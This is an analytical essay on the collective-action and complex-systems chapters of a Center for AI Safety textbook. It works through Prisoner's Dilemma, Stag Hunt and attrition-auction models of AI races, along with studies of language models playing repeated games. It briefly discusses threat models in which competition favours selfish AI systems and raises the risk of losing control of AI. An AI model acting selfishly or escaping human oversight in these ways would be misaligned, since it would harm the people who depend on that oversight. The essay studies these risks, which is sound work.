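# Collective action problems and complex systems in the Center for AI Safety's textbook

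## The textbook, its two chapters and the papers behind them

A collective action problem is a situation in which each member of a group gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Overfishing is the standard example, because every boat profits from a bigger catch and the stock collapses as a result. Economists, biologists and international relations scholars have built models of such situations. Researchers who study AI risks have used these models to ask whether companies and governments, each acting sensibly, could still produce AI systems or wars that none of them wants.

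*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a university textbook by Dan Hendrycks, brings many of the models together. Chapter 7, "Collective Action Problems", covers game theory, bargaining theory and evolutionary theory. Chapter 5, "Complex Systems", covers systems of many interconnected parts whose collective behaviour nobody can in practice work out by studying each part alone.

### The book and its readers

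Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He developed GELU, a mathematical function in many neural networks, and MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge. In the textbook's acknowledgments, he credits Ivo Andrews, Sasha Cadariu, Avital Morris and David Lambert with major contributions to Chapter 7, and Laura Hiscott and Max Heitmann with major contributions to Chapter 5.

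The text went online in 2024, before a first course that ran from July to October. Hendrycks posted it as a preprint on 1 November, and CRC Press, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, published the 544-page hardcover on 31 December with a 2025 copyright date. There is also a free open-access edition. The publisher aims the book at upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates in AI safety, ethics and policy, and Hendrycks assumes no background in AI or philosophy. He uses few formulas and tells readers they can follow the main points without them. Using so few formulas constrains Chapter 7, because its tools come from mathematical literatures in which the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

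The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes the course as free and taking about five hours a week, with nine weeks of facilitated small-group discussion followed by a four-week personal project. Connor Smith (2025), the Center's program manager, wrote in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a notice to an academic mailing list, that more than 500 students had taken the course by June 2025.

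Independent reviews are hard to find. The public response consists mostly of endorsements at the front of the book, from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Boaz Barak. Bengio singles out its account of the coordination problems that societies will have to solve. Barak recommends it even to readers who disagree with some of the arguments. These endorsements don't show whether specialists in game theory or evolutionary biology think the book makes good use of the tools it borrows from their fields.

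### Explicit models in place of implicit ones

Hendrycks writes in the introduction that most people think about AI risk through conceptual models they never spell out. He wants to replace these with "explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology and other fields. For example, someone who assumes that a safe AI system makes for a safe world is using a model, perhaps without noticing. Writing the model down allows others to find the step that fails.

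The promise to be "explicit" is easier to check than the promise to be "time-tested". In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had earlier applied "time-tested" to methods of hazard analysis that, they wrote, had helped dozens of industries run dangerous systems without catastrophe. That is a record of practical success. A game-theoretic model is time-tested in a different sense, because generations of scholars have found it useful for thinking about incentives. Its age is little evidence of whether AI companies' incentives have the structure it assumes.

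The eight chapters fall into three parts. Chapters 1 and 2 survey catastrophic risks and explain how AI systems work. Chapters 3 to 5, "Safety", move from single AI systems to the organisations that run them and then to complex systems in general. Chapters 6 to 8, "Ethics and Society", cover the values AI systems should serve, collective action problems and governance. Chapter 7, on collective action problems, is more than eighty pages long, about twice the length of Chapter 5, on complex systems. Chapter 1 sorts the causes of catastrophe into malicious use, AI races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs, and Hendrycks loosely assigns the races to Chapter 7. He assigns none of these categories to Chapter 5, which supplies vocabulary for the other chapters.

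### The earlier papers

Much of the material in the two chapters has a longer history. Five earlier works matter most:

- Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, gave machine learning researchers a list of four technical problems: making systems robust, monitoring them, aligning them with human values, and reducing hazards in the settings where people use them. Competitive pressure comes in as a reason to start early, with Boeing's 737 MAX as the warning.
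- *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is a guide to analysing existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat safety as a property of a whole complex system and name an AI arms race as one example of a societal risk.
- *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of web posts from 2022, set out a research programme with three pillars: the working habits of the machine learning field, care not to advance AI capabilities in the name of safety, and attention to the people and institutions around the technology.
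- Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued to a general audience that competition will tend to favour AI systems that spread at humans' expense.
- Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also wrote for a general audience. They introduced the four categories of risk, with invented stories to illustrate them and suggestions for reducing each.

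The 2021 and 2022 works are written for AI researchers. Both 2023 papers open with a footnote explaining that, unlike most of the authors' writing, they use a simplified style to reach a wide audience. The role of competition also changes, from a reason for doing technical research to a main source of danger.

Chapter 1 of the textbook largely repeats the *Overview*, with long stretches matching word for word, including the Tokyo subway attack, the Ford Pinto and the stories. Some edits are small. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues described enthusiasm for unrestricted AI development as "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and executives, and the textbook drops "alarmingly". The large change is that Chapter 1 omits the policy suggestions and the "Positive Vision" of a safer world that end the paper's discussions of malicious use and of AI races, although the chapter still promises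 strategies against each danger. Chapter 8 covers several of the same measures, including safety regulation, legal liability and a joint international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

Chapter 1 and the 2023 *Overview* are the same text, so their agreement doesn't corroborate their claims. The new work on competition is in Chapter 7. There Hendrycks writes out the games that the *Overview* mentions only in passing as "classic game-theoretic dilemmas," so readers can check them.

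### Traffic, trees and structural risk

Structural risk comes from the incentives and interactions of many actors, and it can arise without a faulty system or a malicious actor. Hendrycks and his co-authors judge in Chapter 1 that if humanity were to suffer an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason would be that nobody had managed to get the competing developers and states to stop together. In that sentence they rank the dangers but don't give a probability for any of them.

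Chapter 7 opens with an example from outside AI, a traffic jam. Every driver wants to arrive quickly and is held up only by the car in front. If all the drivers set off together and accelerated at the same rate, the jam would clear. They cannot coordinate this without an outside signal, so each one stops and starts in response to the others.

The second case is the Rockefeller forest of Northern California, where the trees average more than 350 feet. Growing taller gets a tree more light only if it outgrows its neighbours, and a tall trunk takes energy to grow and may break. Hendrycks points out that if every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light while using much less energy. But no tree can make the others stay shorter. He finds the same pattern in people who work long hours to keep up with rivals, and in states that arm because their neighbours do. Competitors sacrifice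 something they value for an advantage, the others do the same, and they all lose what they sacrificed without getting ahead.

He claims this structure only for "most" of his examples, and the traffic jam is the exception. No driver gains by holding up the queue, and drivers would gladly follow a signal if they had one. A tree that stayed short would lose its light, so a signal to stop growing would achieve nothing without enforcement. AI policy contains both kinds of problem. If two laboratories would each like to test their models longer, provided the other does too, they may need only a reliable way to tell each other so. But if each would rather skip the tests whatever the other does, talking will not help.

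Hendrycks draws the chapter's central claim from these cases, which is that steering each agent is not enough to steer the system. Even if AI systems are loyal and their operators mean well, the way they interact can still lead to bad outcomes. This is right as a claim about what can happen, and a single example is enough to prove it. Hendrycks goes further when he writes that a collective of agents poses a greater danger than the sum of its parts. That is sometimes true, but agents also check one another, and the examples of jams and forests don't show which effect will be larger among AI developers.

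His remark that trouble can arise even among agents who share the same goals is also ambiguous. The drivers all want to arrive quickly, but each wants it for himself. The trees are in the same position, if they can be said to have goals. If they cared about the health of the whole forest, they would have no reason to race for height. Shared goals in that stronger sense would remove the motive to compete and leave only the difficulty of coordinating.

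Hendrycks then divides the risks into two groups, a division he calls crude. *Multi-human dynamics* arise among the companies and states that build and adopt AI. Developers may cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind, and armed forces may adopt hazardous systems for fear of losing a war. Persuading them that the technology is dangerous may not slow them down, since they may accept a high risk to stay in the race. *Multi-AI dynamics* arise among AI systems that act with less and less human oversight. Hendrycks worries that evolutionary pressure may favour selfish behaviour, that the mechanisms that make cooperation possible may also encourage favouritism and hostility to outsiders, and that AI systems may threaten or fight one another. The two groups call for different evidence, because companies and states have long records of competing with each other, while AI systems have a very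 short record of dealing with one another on their own account.

### A small vocabulary of games

Four terms recur throughout Chapter 7. Suppose a coffee roaster chooses whether to fill a café's order with good or cheap beans, and the café's owner chooses whether to order a lot or a little before tasting any. The table gives two numbers for each outcome, with the roaster's first.

| | Café orders a lot | Café orders a little |
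|---|---|---|
| Roaster uses good beans | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Roaster uses cheap beans | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

The numbers are *payoffs*, and a higher payoff means the player values that outcome more. Game theorists usually assume that players are rational, which here means only that they act as though maximising their own payoff.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The roaster's dominant strategy is to supply cheap beans, which bring it 4 instead of 3 if the order is large and 2 instead of 1 if it is small. The café has none, because it does better with a large order if the beans are good (3 against 2) and with a small order if they are cheap (1 against 0).

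A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one here is cheap beans and a small order. If only one of them switched, its payoff would fall, from 2 to 1 for the roaster or from 1 to 0 for the café.

An outcome is *Pareto inefficient* if some other outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. The equilibrium in the table is Pareto inefficient because good beans and a large order would raise the roaster's payoff from 2 to 3 and the café's from 1 to 3.

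Hendrycks gives the standard definition of a Nash equilibrium, but just before it he describes the players as unwilling to change their choices even if their partner changed theirs, which is a description of dominance. In the coffee example, the outcome is an equilibrium even though the café would change its order if the roaster changed the beans. The slip is harmless in a game where both players have dominant strategies, but it would mislead in a game with two equilibria, where the best choice depends on what the other player does.

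Pareto inefficiency also depends only on the players' payoffs. The table leaves out the café's customers, who drink the cheap coffee. A model of an AI race between two companies likewise leaves out most of humanity.

### Three questions for every tool

Any of the tools in Chapters 5 and 7 can serve either as an illustration or as a model with stated assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. To tell which it is, it helps to ask whether Hendrycks states the model, whether he derives the conclusion from it, and whether anyone has measured the relevant quantities for AI.

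The forest example shows the kind of answer the questions require. Hendrycks describes it in words, but a little arithmetic turns it into a model. Suppose that, of two neighbouring trees, the taller gains 7 units of energy from extra light for each foot it has over the other. Suppose also that growing a trunk *h* feet tall takes *h*²/100 units, so that the last foot takes about *h*/50. A tree then gains by growing as long as *h*/50 is less than 7, which means up to 350 feet, whatever its neighbour does. Both trees reach 350 feet, neither shades the other, and each has used 1,225 units. At 150 feet they would divide the light in the same way and use 225 units each. But neither tree stays at 150 feet, because one more foot takes about 3 units and brings in 7.

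This version passes the first two tests. It states its assumptions, and the waste follows from them. Light depends on relative height and energy use on absolute height, so an equal cut for everyone saves energy and changes nothing else. Not every argument in Chapter 7 does as well, and the confidence of the conclusions differs between the printed book and its website. In print, Hendrycks predicts that natural selection "will promote AIs that behave selfishly", a claim that needs a derivation. *Collective Action Problems*, the summary page on the website, makes the weaker claim that Darwinian theory "may also provide a useful lens", which only suggests where to look.

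The forest model fails outright on the third question because the 7 and the 100 are made-up numbers chosen to give 350 feet. A forester could replace them with measurements. For AI, the corresponding quantities would include how much a company or state gains from being a few months ahead and how much danger it adds by skipping a round of tests. These quantities matter because the structure of a race does not determine how bad it will be. If a foot of advantage were worth 3 units instead of 7, the two trees would still compete, but they would stop at 150 feet without any outside limit.

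## The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Hendrycks starts with the best-known model of a collective action problem. The police have caught two would-be thieves, Alice and Bob, breaking into a house, and hold them in separate cells. The police suspect a planned burglary but can prove only trespassing, so they offer each suspect a deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight years. The table gives the years in prison for each outcome, so lower numbers are better. Alice's sentence is listed first.

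| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | 1, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Alice confesses | 0, 8 | 3, 3 |

Cooperating means staying silent, which helps the other suspect, and defecting means confessing. Confessing saves Alice one year if Bob stays silent and five years if he confesses, so it is her dominant strategy. The same is true for Bob, so both confess and serve three years each. They would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

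Readers can change these numbers, which the 2023 *Overview* did not give, and see how the game changes. Hendrycks also applies the game to political parties that smear each other, shopkeepers who undercut each other and states that arm against each other, but he gives no payoffs for any of them. The arms race is the weakest example, because it is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if a state would want to arm even when it was certain that its neighbours had disarmed, and not just when it expected them to arm.

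### Changing the payoffs

One way out of the dilemma is to make confessing less attractive. Hendrycks takes the case of a crime group that punishes members who talk to the police. If the punishment is as bad as three more years in prison, the table becomes:

| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | 1, 1 | 8, 3 |
| Alice confesses | 3, 8 | 6, 6 |

Alice now does better by staying silent if Bob stays silent (1 year instead of 3), but she still does better by confessing if he confesses (6 years instead of 8). Mutual silence and mutual confession are therefore both equilibria. This game is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Hendrycks's loose wording about Nash equilibrium on page 372 is misleading for this kind of game, because a silent Alice would change her choice if Bob changed his.

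Alice's best choice now depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to stay silent. Her own silence shortens her sentence by two years if he stays silent and lengthens it by two if he confesses, so it is the better choice if she thinks he is more likely than not to stay silent. If the penalty were below one year, confessing would still be dominant, and if it were above five, silence would be. Between those limits, a higher penalty reduces the trust Alice needs, from a 75% chance of Bob's silence at two years to 25% at four. A fine on AI companies that skip safety tests could work in the same way, making mutual caution possible without guaranteeing it.

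The other remedy is altruism. Hendrycks writes that agents who valued their partner's payoff as much as their own "would converge on cooperation", because mutual silence brings the lowest total sentence, two years. But if Alice expects Bob to confess, her silence would bring the total to eight years and her confession would bring it to six, so even a perfectly altruistic Alice confesses. Altruism therefore also turns the game into a Stag Hunt, though an easier one, since a 25% chance that Bob stays silent is now enough to justify Alice's silence.

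This result comes from the length of the eight-year sentence. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, uses a version in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. With those payoffs, equal concern for both players does make cooperation dominant. So Hendrycks's claim holds for some Prisoner's Dilemmas, but not for the one in his textbook.

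His AI example also mixes the two remedies. He proposes to target the values of AI companies, but his example is regulation, which changes what a company earns by taking risks and may not change its values.

### The chance of another round

People and companies usually meet more than once, so each can reward or punish what the other did before. Hendrycks explains this in words, and a short calculation shows how likely another round must be for cooperation to make sense. Suppose that after every round, Alice and Bob play again with probability *d*. Both follow the strategy he calls "grudger", better known as grim trigger, in which a player stays silent until the other confesses and then confesses in every later round.

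If Alice confesses now, she saves one year. In every later round she serves three years instead of one, a loss of two. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so confessing does not pay as long as

2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* ≥ 1/3.

A one-in-three chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation, but this threshold depends on the payoffs. Most researchers give a player 5 points for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. A defector then gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each later round, so the threshold rises to one half. The calculation also assumes that each player sees what the other did. A company that cannot tell whether its rival has skipped a safety test cannot retaliate for it.

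### A known last round

Cooperation of this kind needs an uncertain ending. If both players know which round is the last, neither can punish the other for confessing in it, so both confess. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they confess there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hendrycks explains this argument, called backward induction, correctly. But he introduces it by claiming that defection is "still the dominant strategy" when agents know how many times they will interact, which is wrong for the game as a whole.

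Always confessing is not a dominant strategy when the game is repeated, because a dominant strategy must be best against every opponent. Suppose Alice plays two rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that stays silent in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If she confesses twice, she goes free in the first round and serves three years for the second. If she stays silent and then confesses, she serves one year for the first round and none for the second. Confessing is dominant only in the last round. The argument for confessing extends to earlier rounds only if Alice is also sure that Bob will confess in the last round whatever she does and, in longer games, that he is equally sure about her.

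This distinction affects Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems that meet repeatedly may cooperate, but "only if they are sufficiently uncertain" about whether their dealings are about to end. The condition holds for players who reason backward from the last round and expect each other to do the same. People mostly do not reason this way. Affonso (2026) reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that in experiments, 10 to 20% of human players typically still cooperate in a round they know is the last.

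Researchers can also misapply the benchmark. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged language models against constant defection, although nobody had told the models when the game would end. The second version withdrew the comparison.

### What repetition permits

Hendrycks rightly warns against assuming that repetition is enough for cooperation, but he leaves out the folk theorem from game theory, which explains why. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of it. If the chance of another round is high enough, players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game by threatening to return to that equilibrium as soon as anyone deviates.

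The theorem shows that cooperation can last, but it does not show that players will arrive at it. If Bob is going to confess in every round whatever happens, Alice can only do the same, so permanent confession remains an equilibrium however long they expect to play. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, which makes ten rounds on average, and each player chooses between grim trigger and always confessing. Alice can expect to serve this many years:

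| | Bob plays grim trigger | Bob always confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays grim trigger | 10 | 35 |
| Alice always confesses | 27 | 30 |

This is again a Stag Hunt. Grim trigger saves Alice 17 years if Bob plays it too and adds 5 if he does not, so she should choose it if she thinks there is at least a 23% chance that he will play it. Like the three-year penalty, repetition makes the good outcome stable but leaves the bad one stable too.

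Many equilibria lie in between, and some favour one player. Alice could insist on confessing every fourth round while Bob always stays silent. She would average nine months a round and Bob two years and nine months, which is still better for him than the three years he would get if both confessed. If there is a 95% chance of another round and any breach leads to permanent confession, neither gains by breaking the arrangement. Two AI developers who expect to deal with each other for a long time could likewise settle into careful testing, no testing, or a deal that favours one of them.

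The repeated game does not explain a worsening race, because its payoffs are the same in every round. A player who always confesses never serves more than three years for any one round. Hendrycks writes that repeated interactions can lead to "progressively worse outcomes" and gives the nuclear arms race as his example, but modeling a race that gets worse requires rising stakes.

### Axelrod's tournaments

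Since theory allows so many strategies, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested them against each other on a computer. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores of the first tournament. Fourteen scientists who had studied the game sent in programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points. The runner-up averaged 500, and the random program came last with 276.

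Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any single opponent, which it can never do because it defects only after the other side has. With Hendrycks's prison sentences, tit-for-tat serves 23 years over six rounds against a player who always defects, while its opponent serves 15. But two tit-for-tat players serve only 6 years each, and two constant defectors serve 18 each. If these two types of player meet at random, tit-for-tat players serve less time on average than constant defectors once they make up more than about 36% of the population. As Hendrycks writes, a strategy's success depends on the mix of strategies around it.

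The entrants knew that matches would last 200 rounds, so by backward induction their programs should have defected in every round. But the eight best programs never or almost never defected first. Two of them beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, which is the score they would get by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first and did not know how long matches would last. Tit-for-tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs to run on modern computers and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant that can break out of cycles of retaliation won 31%, so Axelrod could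 have had a different winner with different random numbers.

The tournament's format affected the result more than chance did. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament, divided the 15 programs into three groups in every possible way, and sent the group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these contests, while the original runner-up won 30%. Among the eight best programs alone, tit-for-tat tied for last. The researchers also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had beaten, which put tit-for-tat at the bottom. This ranking is a weaker objection, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma a player can beat its opponent and still do badly.

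### Mistakes and stronger rivals

Tit-for-tat has a worse problem with mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob both play it and Alice confesses once by accident. Bob confesses in the next round, Alice confesses in the round after that, and they keep alternating, with one going free while the other serves eight years. Each serves an average of four years a round, more than if they both always confessed.

A second mistake may return both players to silence or leave them both confessing every round. If both players make random mistakes, even very rarely, then over a long enough match each of the four outcomes in the table occurs in a quarter of the rounds. Each player then averages three years a round, the same as if both always confessed.

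Hendrycks lists a more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, without giving the reason for it. This strategy ends the cycle of retaliation by occasionally cooperating after the other player defects. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last choice after either of the two better payoffs and changes it after either of the two worse ones. If both players use this strategy and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after.

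Tit-for-tat has also faced stronger competition. Knight and colleagues ran a much larger tournament with every strategy available in their software. A companion web post, also titled *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), explains that the best program from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th, and that machine learning had produced almost all of the 15 above it. Axelrod's broader advice has lasted better. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of a study of 195 strategies, describes the winners as nice and reciprocal, as Axelrod had recommended. It also describes them as adaptable and slightly envious, though he had advised against envy.

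### Language models as players

Language models can play these games, so researchers can now test some of what Hendrycks expects of AI systems. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play short repeated games with each other, with simple strategies and with people. In the paper's 2023 preprint, GPT-4 behaved like a grudger, never cooperating again after a single defection unless the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes.

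In theory, a player should cooperate less when another round becomes less likely. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put two models into a population with ten classic strategies, told them the chance that each match would end, and gave the better-scoring players more copies in the next phase. With their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The models cooperated at these rates:

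| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini reacted as the theory predicts, and GPT-4o mini did the opposite. At 25%, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the population figures could easily have been different, but a gap between 2% and 96% is hard to attribute to chance.

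Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found a similar split. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, and inferred its strategy from the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations when the game was more likely to end. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept to the same strategy whether the chance of ending was 1% or 50%.

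They also ran matches that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds. Four of the five models cooperated throughout. GPT-5 defected only in the last round, so it followed only the first step of the backward induction. Hendrycks's "only if" therefore fails for all five, since each cooperated for at least nine rounds while knowing when the match would end.

Models differ a lot in larger comparisons. Affonso tested 25 models on ten games of cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told them how many rounds they would play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, but the largest models, including Opus, played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect. Opus cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves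 and 5% of their defections, so the 57% may mostly reflect how many of the programs were cooperating.

Smaller models show less sign of looking ahead. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a mid-sized model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but unlike people, it did not cooperate less as a known end approached. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Gao and Raffo told five small open models that their partner would change between rounds, which removes most of the reason to cooperate. Several still cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people.

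Instructions can easily override these habits. When Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always. Tewolde and colleagues gave all six of their models that goal, and in single rounds the newer ones nearly always defected. With an 80% chance of another round against the same partner, the models achieved on average 59% of the possible gain from cooperation across four games, compared with 7% without repetition. They missed the other 41% even though the folk theorem guarantees that full cooperation was an equilibrium in those games. When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that scored best, the share of the gain achieved rose to 99%.

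Mistakes reduce cooperation among strategies written by language models, much as they do with tit-for-tat. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write complete strategies, some aggressive and some cooperative, and simulated small populations in which successful strategies spread. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, populations ended up all-cooperative less often in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 70% of runs to 42%.

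These habits can change from one language model to the next. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to under 2% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over a few generations. A company that upgrades the model behind its negotiating agent may therefore make the agent much more or less cooperative without meaning to.

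## AI races as games of risk

Besides the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Hendrycks uses two models of AI races in which the danger can rise. The attrition model covers companies that cut corners on safety, and the security dilemma covers states that arm themselves with AI.

Hendrycks uses the release of the first chatbots as an example of a corporate race. Some companies held theirs back for fear of spreading misinformation. Others released early and won attention and investment, and the cautious companies then hurried to catch up. He describes the early releases as a switch from cooperating to defecting, and uses the attrition model to estimate how far such a race could go.

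### Bidding with risk

In the attrition model, companies compete for a prize as in an auction, but each bids a chance of catastrophe instead of money. The company that tolerates the most risk wins the prize, unless the catastrophe happens. Hendrycks compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. He writes that two competitors with the same understanding of the race will each accept a 33% chance of an outcome as bad as winning would be good. Since market pressure may lead companies to value winning almost as much as survival, he concludes that they might accept a 33% chance of existential catastrophe.

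Hendrycks calls this a toy model and does not derive the 33%. His description also mixes two kinds of auction. He writes that both competitors pay their full bids, but in Chicken the danger stops when the first driver swerves, so the winner doesn't take the full risk they were willing to take. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) distinguishes the all-pay auction from the war of attrition, in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid.

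### Where the 33% comes from

The figure goes back to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), a handbook chapter in which Dafoe asks how much risk of nuclear war a leader would accept to win a race for powerful AI. The chapter cites a textbook on algorithmic game theory for the typical result that, in an auction with two bidders, each bidder's average payment is a third of the prize's average value to that bidder. If winning the race is as good as nuclear war is bad, the equivalent of paying a third of the prize's value is accepting a 33% chance of war.

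The auction result is correct, but it depends on conditions that Hendrycks leaves out. Suppose each bidder knows only its own value for the prize, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the bidder with the higher value wins and pays the other's value, the auctioneer receives about 33 on average, because the lower of two such random numbers averages a third of the range. A theorem called revenue equivalence extends this to many other auctions, including ones in which the loser also pays. Each bidder therefore pays about 17 on average, half of the 33 and a third of the average value of 50.

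This third is an average across bidders who value the prize differently. If everyone pays their bid, a bidder who values the prize at 50 bids a quarter of that value, and one who values it at 100 bids half. Hendrycks treats the average as a level of risk that every competitor will accept.

The result also depends on how much the bidders know about each other. The average payment rises to 49% of the prize if both know that it is worth between 90 and 100 to the other, and to exactly half if both know that they value it equally. Baye and colleagues prove that in the equal-value case there is only one equilibrium, in which each bidder picks a random bid between zero and the full value of the prize and neither can expect to gain anything. Hendrycks's two well-informed competitors resemble this case more than the one with private values, so 50% would suit his description better than 33%. Dafoe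 also mentions a figure of 50%, from economists' models of contests for favours, but Hendrycks repeats only the 33% figure.

Hendrycks cites Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) for the attrition model itself, but that paper contains no such third. Maynard Smith studied animals that display at each other until one gives up. No fixed level of persistence is stable. If all animals hold out equally long, one that holds out slightly longer wins every contest, and if holding out takes effort worth more than half the prize, one that gives up at once does better. The stable strategy is to choose at random how long to hold out, so that the effort an animal is willing to put in averages the full value of the prize. The contest ends when the first animal gives up, so on average each puts in effort worth half the prize.

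About 37% of the time, an animal using this strategy is prepared to give up more than the prize is worth. That makes sense when animals give up time and energy, as Maynard Smith had in mind. But if competitors instead accept a risk of catastrophe, and catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, giving up more than the prize is worth would mean a risk above 100%. The animal model therefore needs changes before it can describe AI companies.

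Maynard Smith also shows how animals can avoid the contest. If both can see a difference between them, such as which arrived first, they can follow a stable convention that the later arrival retreats at once, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a continuum of lopsided equilibria in wars of attrition where each side knows only its own stakes. AI companies are easy to tell apart, so in theory the others might concede to the leader. Unequal stakes also reduce bidding. Under Baye and colleagues' formulas, if one company values the prize at 100 and its rival values it at 50, the rival stays out half the time and the two bids total 37.5 on average, compared with 100 if both value the prize at 100.

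### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation also gives 33%. Neither Hendrycks nor Dafoe presents it, so it is only a reconstruction of what the number could mean. Suppose two equal companies race for a prize worth *X*. A catastrophe cancels the prize and costs each of them *X*, while the loser of a safe race is no worse off than before. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, each company can expect

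(1 − *q*)*X*/2 − *qX*,

which is zero when *q* is 1/3. Above that level, both would prefer that there had been no race. With *n* equal companies the limit is 1/(*n* + 1), so it falls to 25% for three companies and 17% for five.

On this reading, companies tolerate less risk when they have more rivals. In the auction, more rivals mean more risk if every company's bid adds to the danger, because three bidders with private values pay a total of 50, compared with 33 for two.

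The break-even calculation compares racing with a world in which nobody races, but no company can bring about that world alone. If a rival will create a 20% risk of catastrophe whatever the company does, staying out means bearing that risk with no chance of the prize, so joining is better as long as the total risk stays below 47%. In general the limit is (1 + 2*r*)/3, where *r* is the risk from the rival alone. If *r* is 33%, the limit is 56%. If both companies come to regard 56% as a danger they face anyway, the next limit is 70%, and repeating the step moves the limit toward 100%, even though the prize stays the same.

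The limit also assumes that the loser survives. Hendrycks describes the prize as the companies' "continued existence", so the loser goes out of business. A company that considers this as bad as the catastrophe would race at any risk of catastrophe short of certainty.

Hendrycks and colleagues used similar reasoning in the 2023 *Overview*, without a formal model. They imagine military leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war unless they develop AI weapons that carry a 10% risk of extinction, and write that rational leaders may accept that risk. Whether this is rational depends on how much worse than defeat the leaders consider extinction, which the *Overview* doesn't specify. If the weapons made defeat impossible, developing them would be rational only if the leaders considered extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. If the weapons still left a 50% chance of defeat, the limit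 would be 5.4 times. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

The *Overview* also mentions President Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". The auction models happen to produce the same two figures, but Kennedy was estimating the danger of a single crisis, which cannot confirm a model of how much danger leaders will accept.

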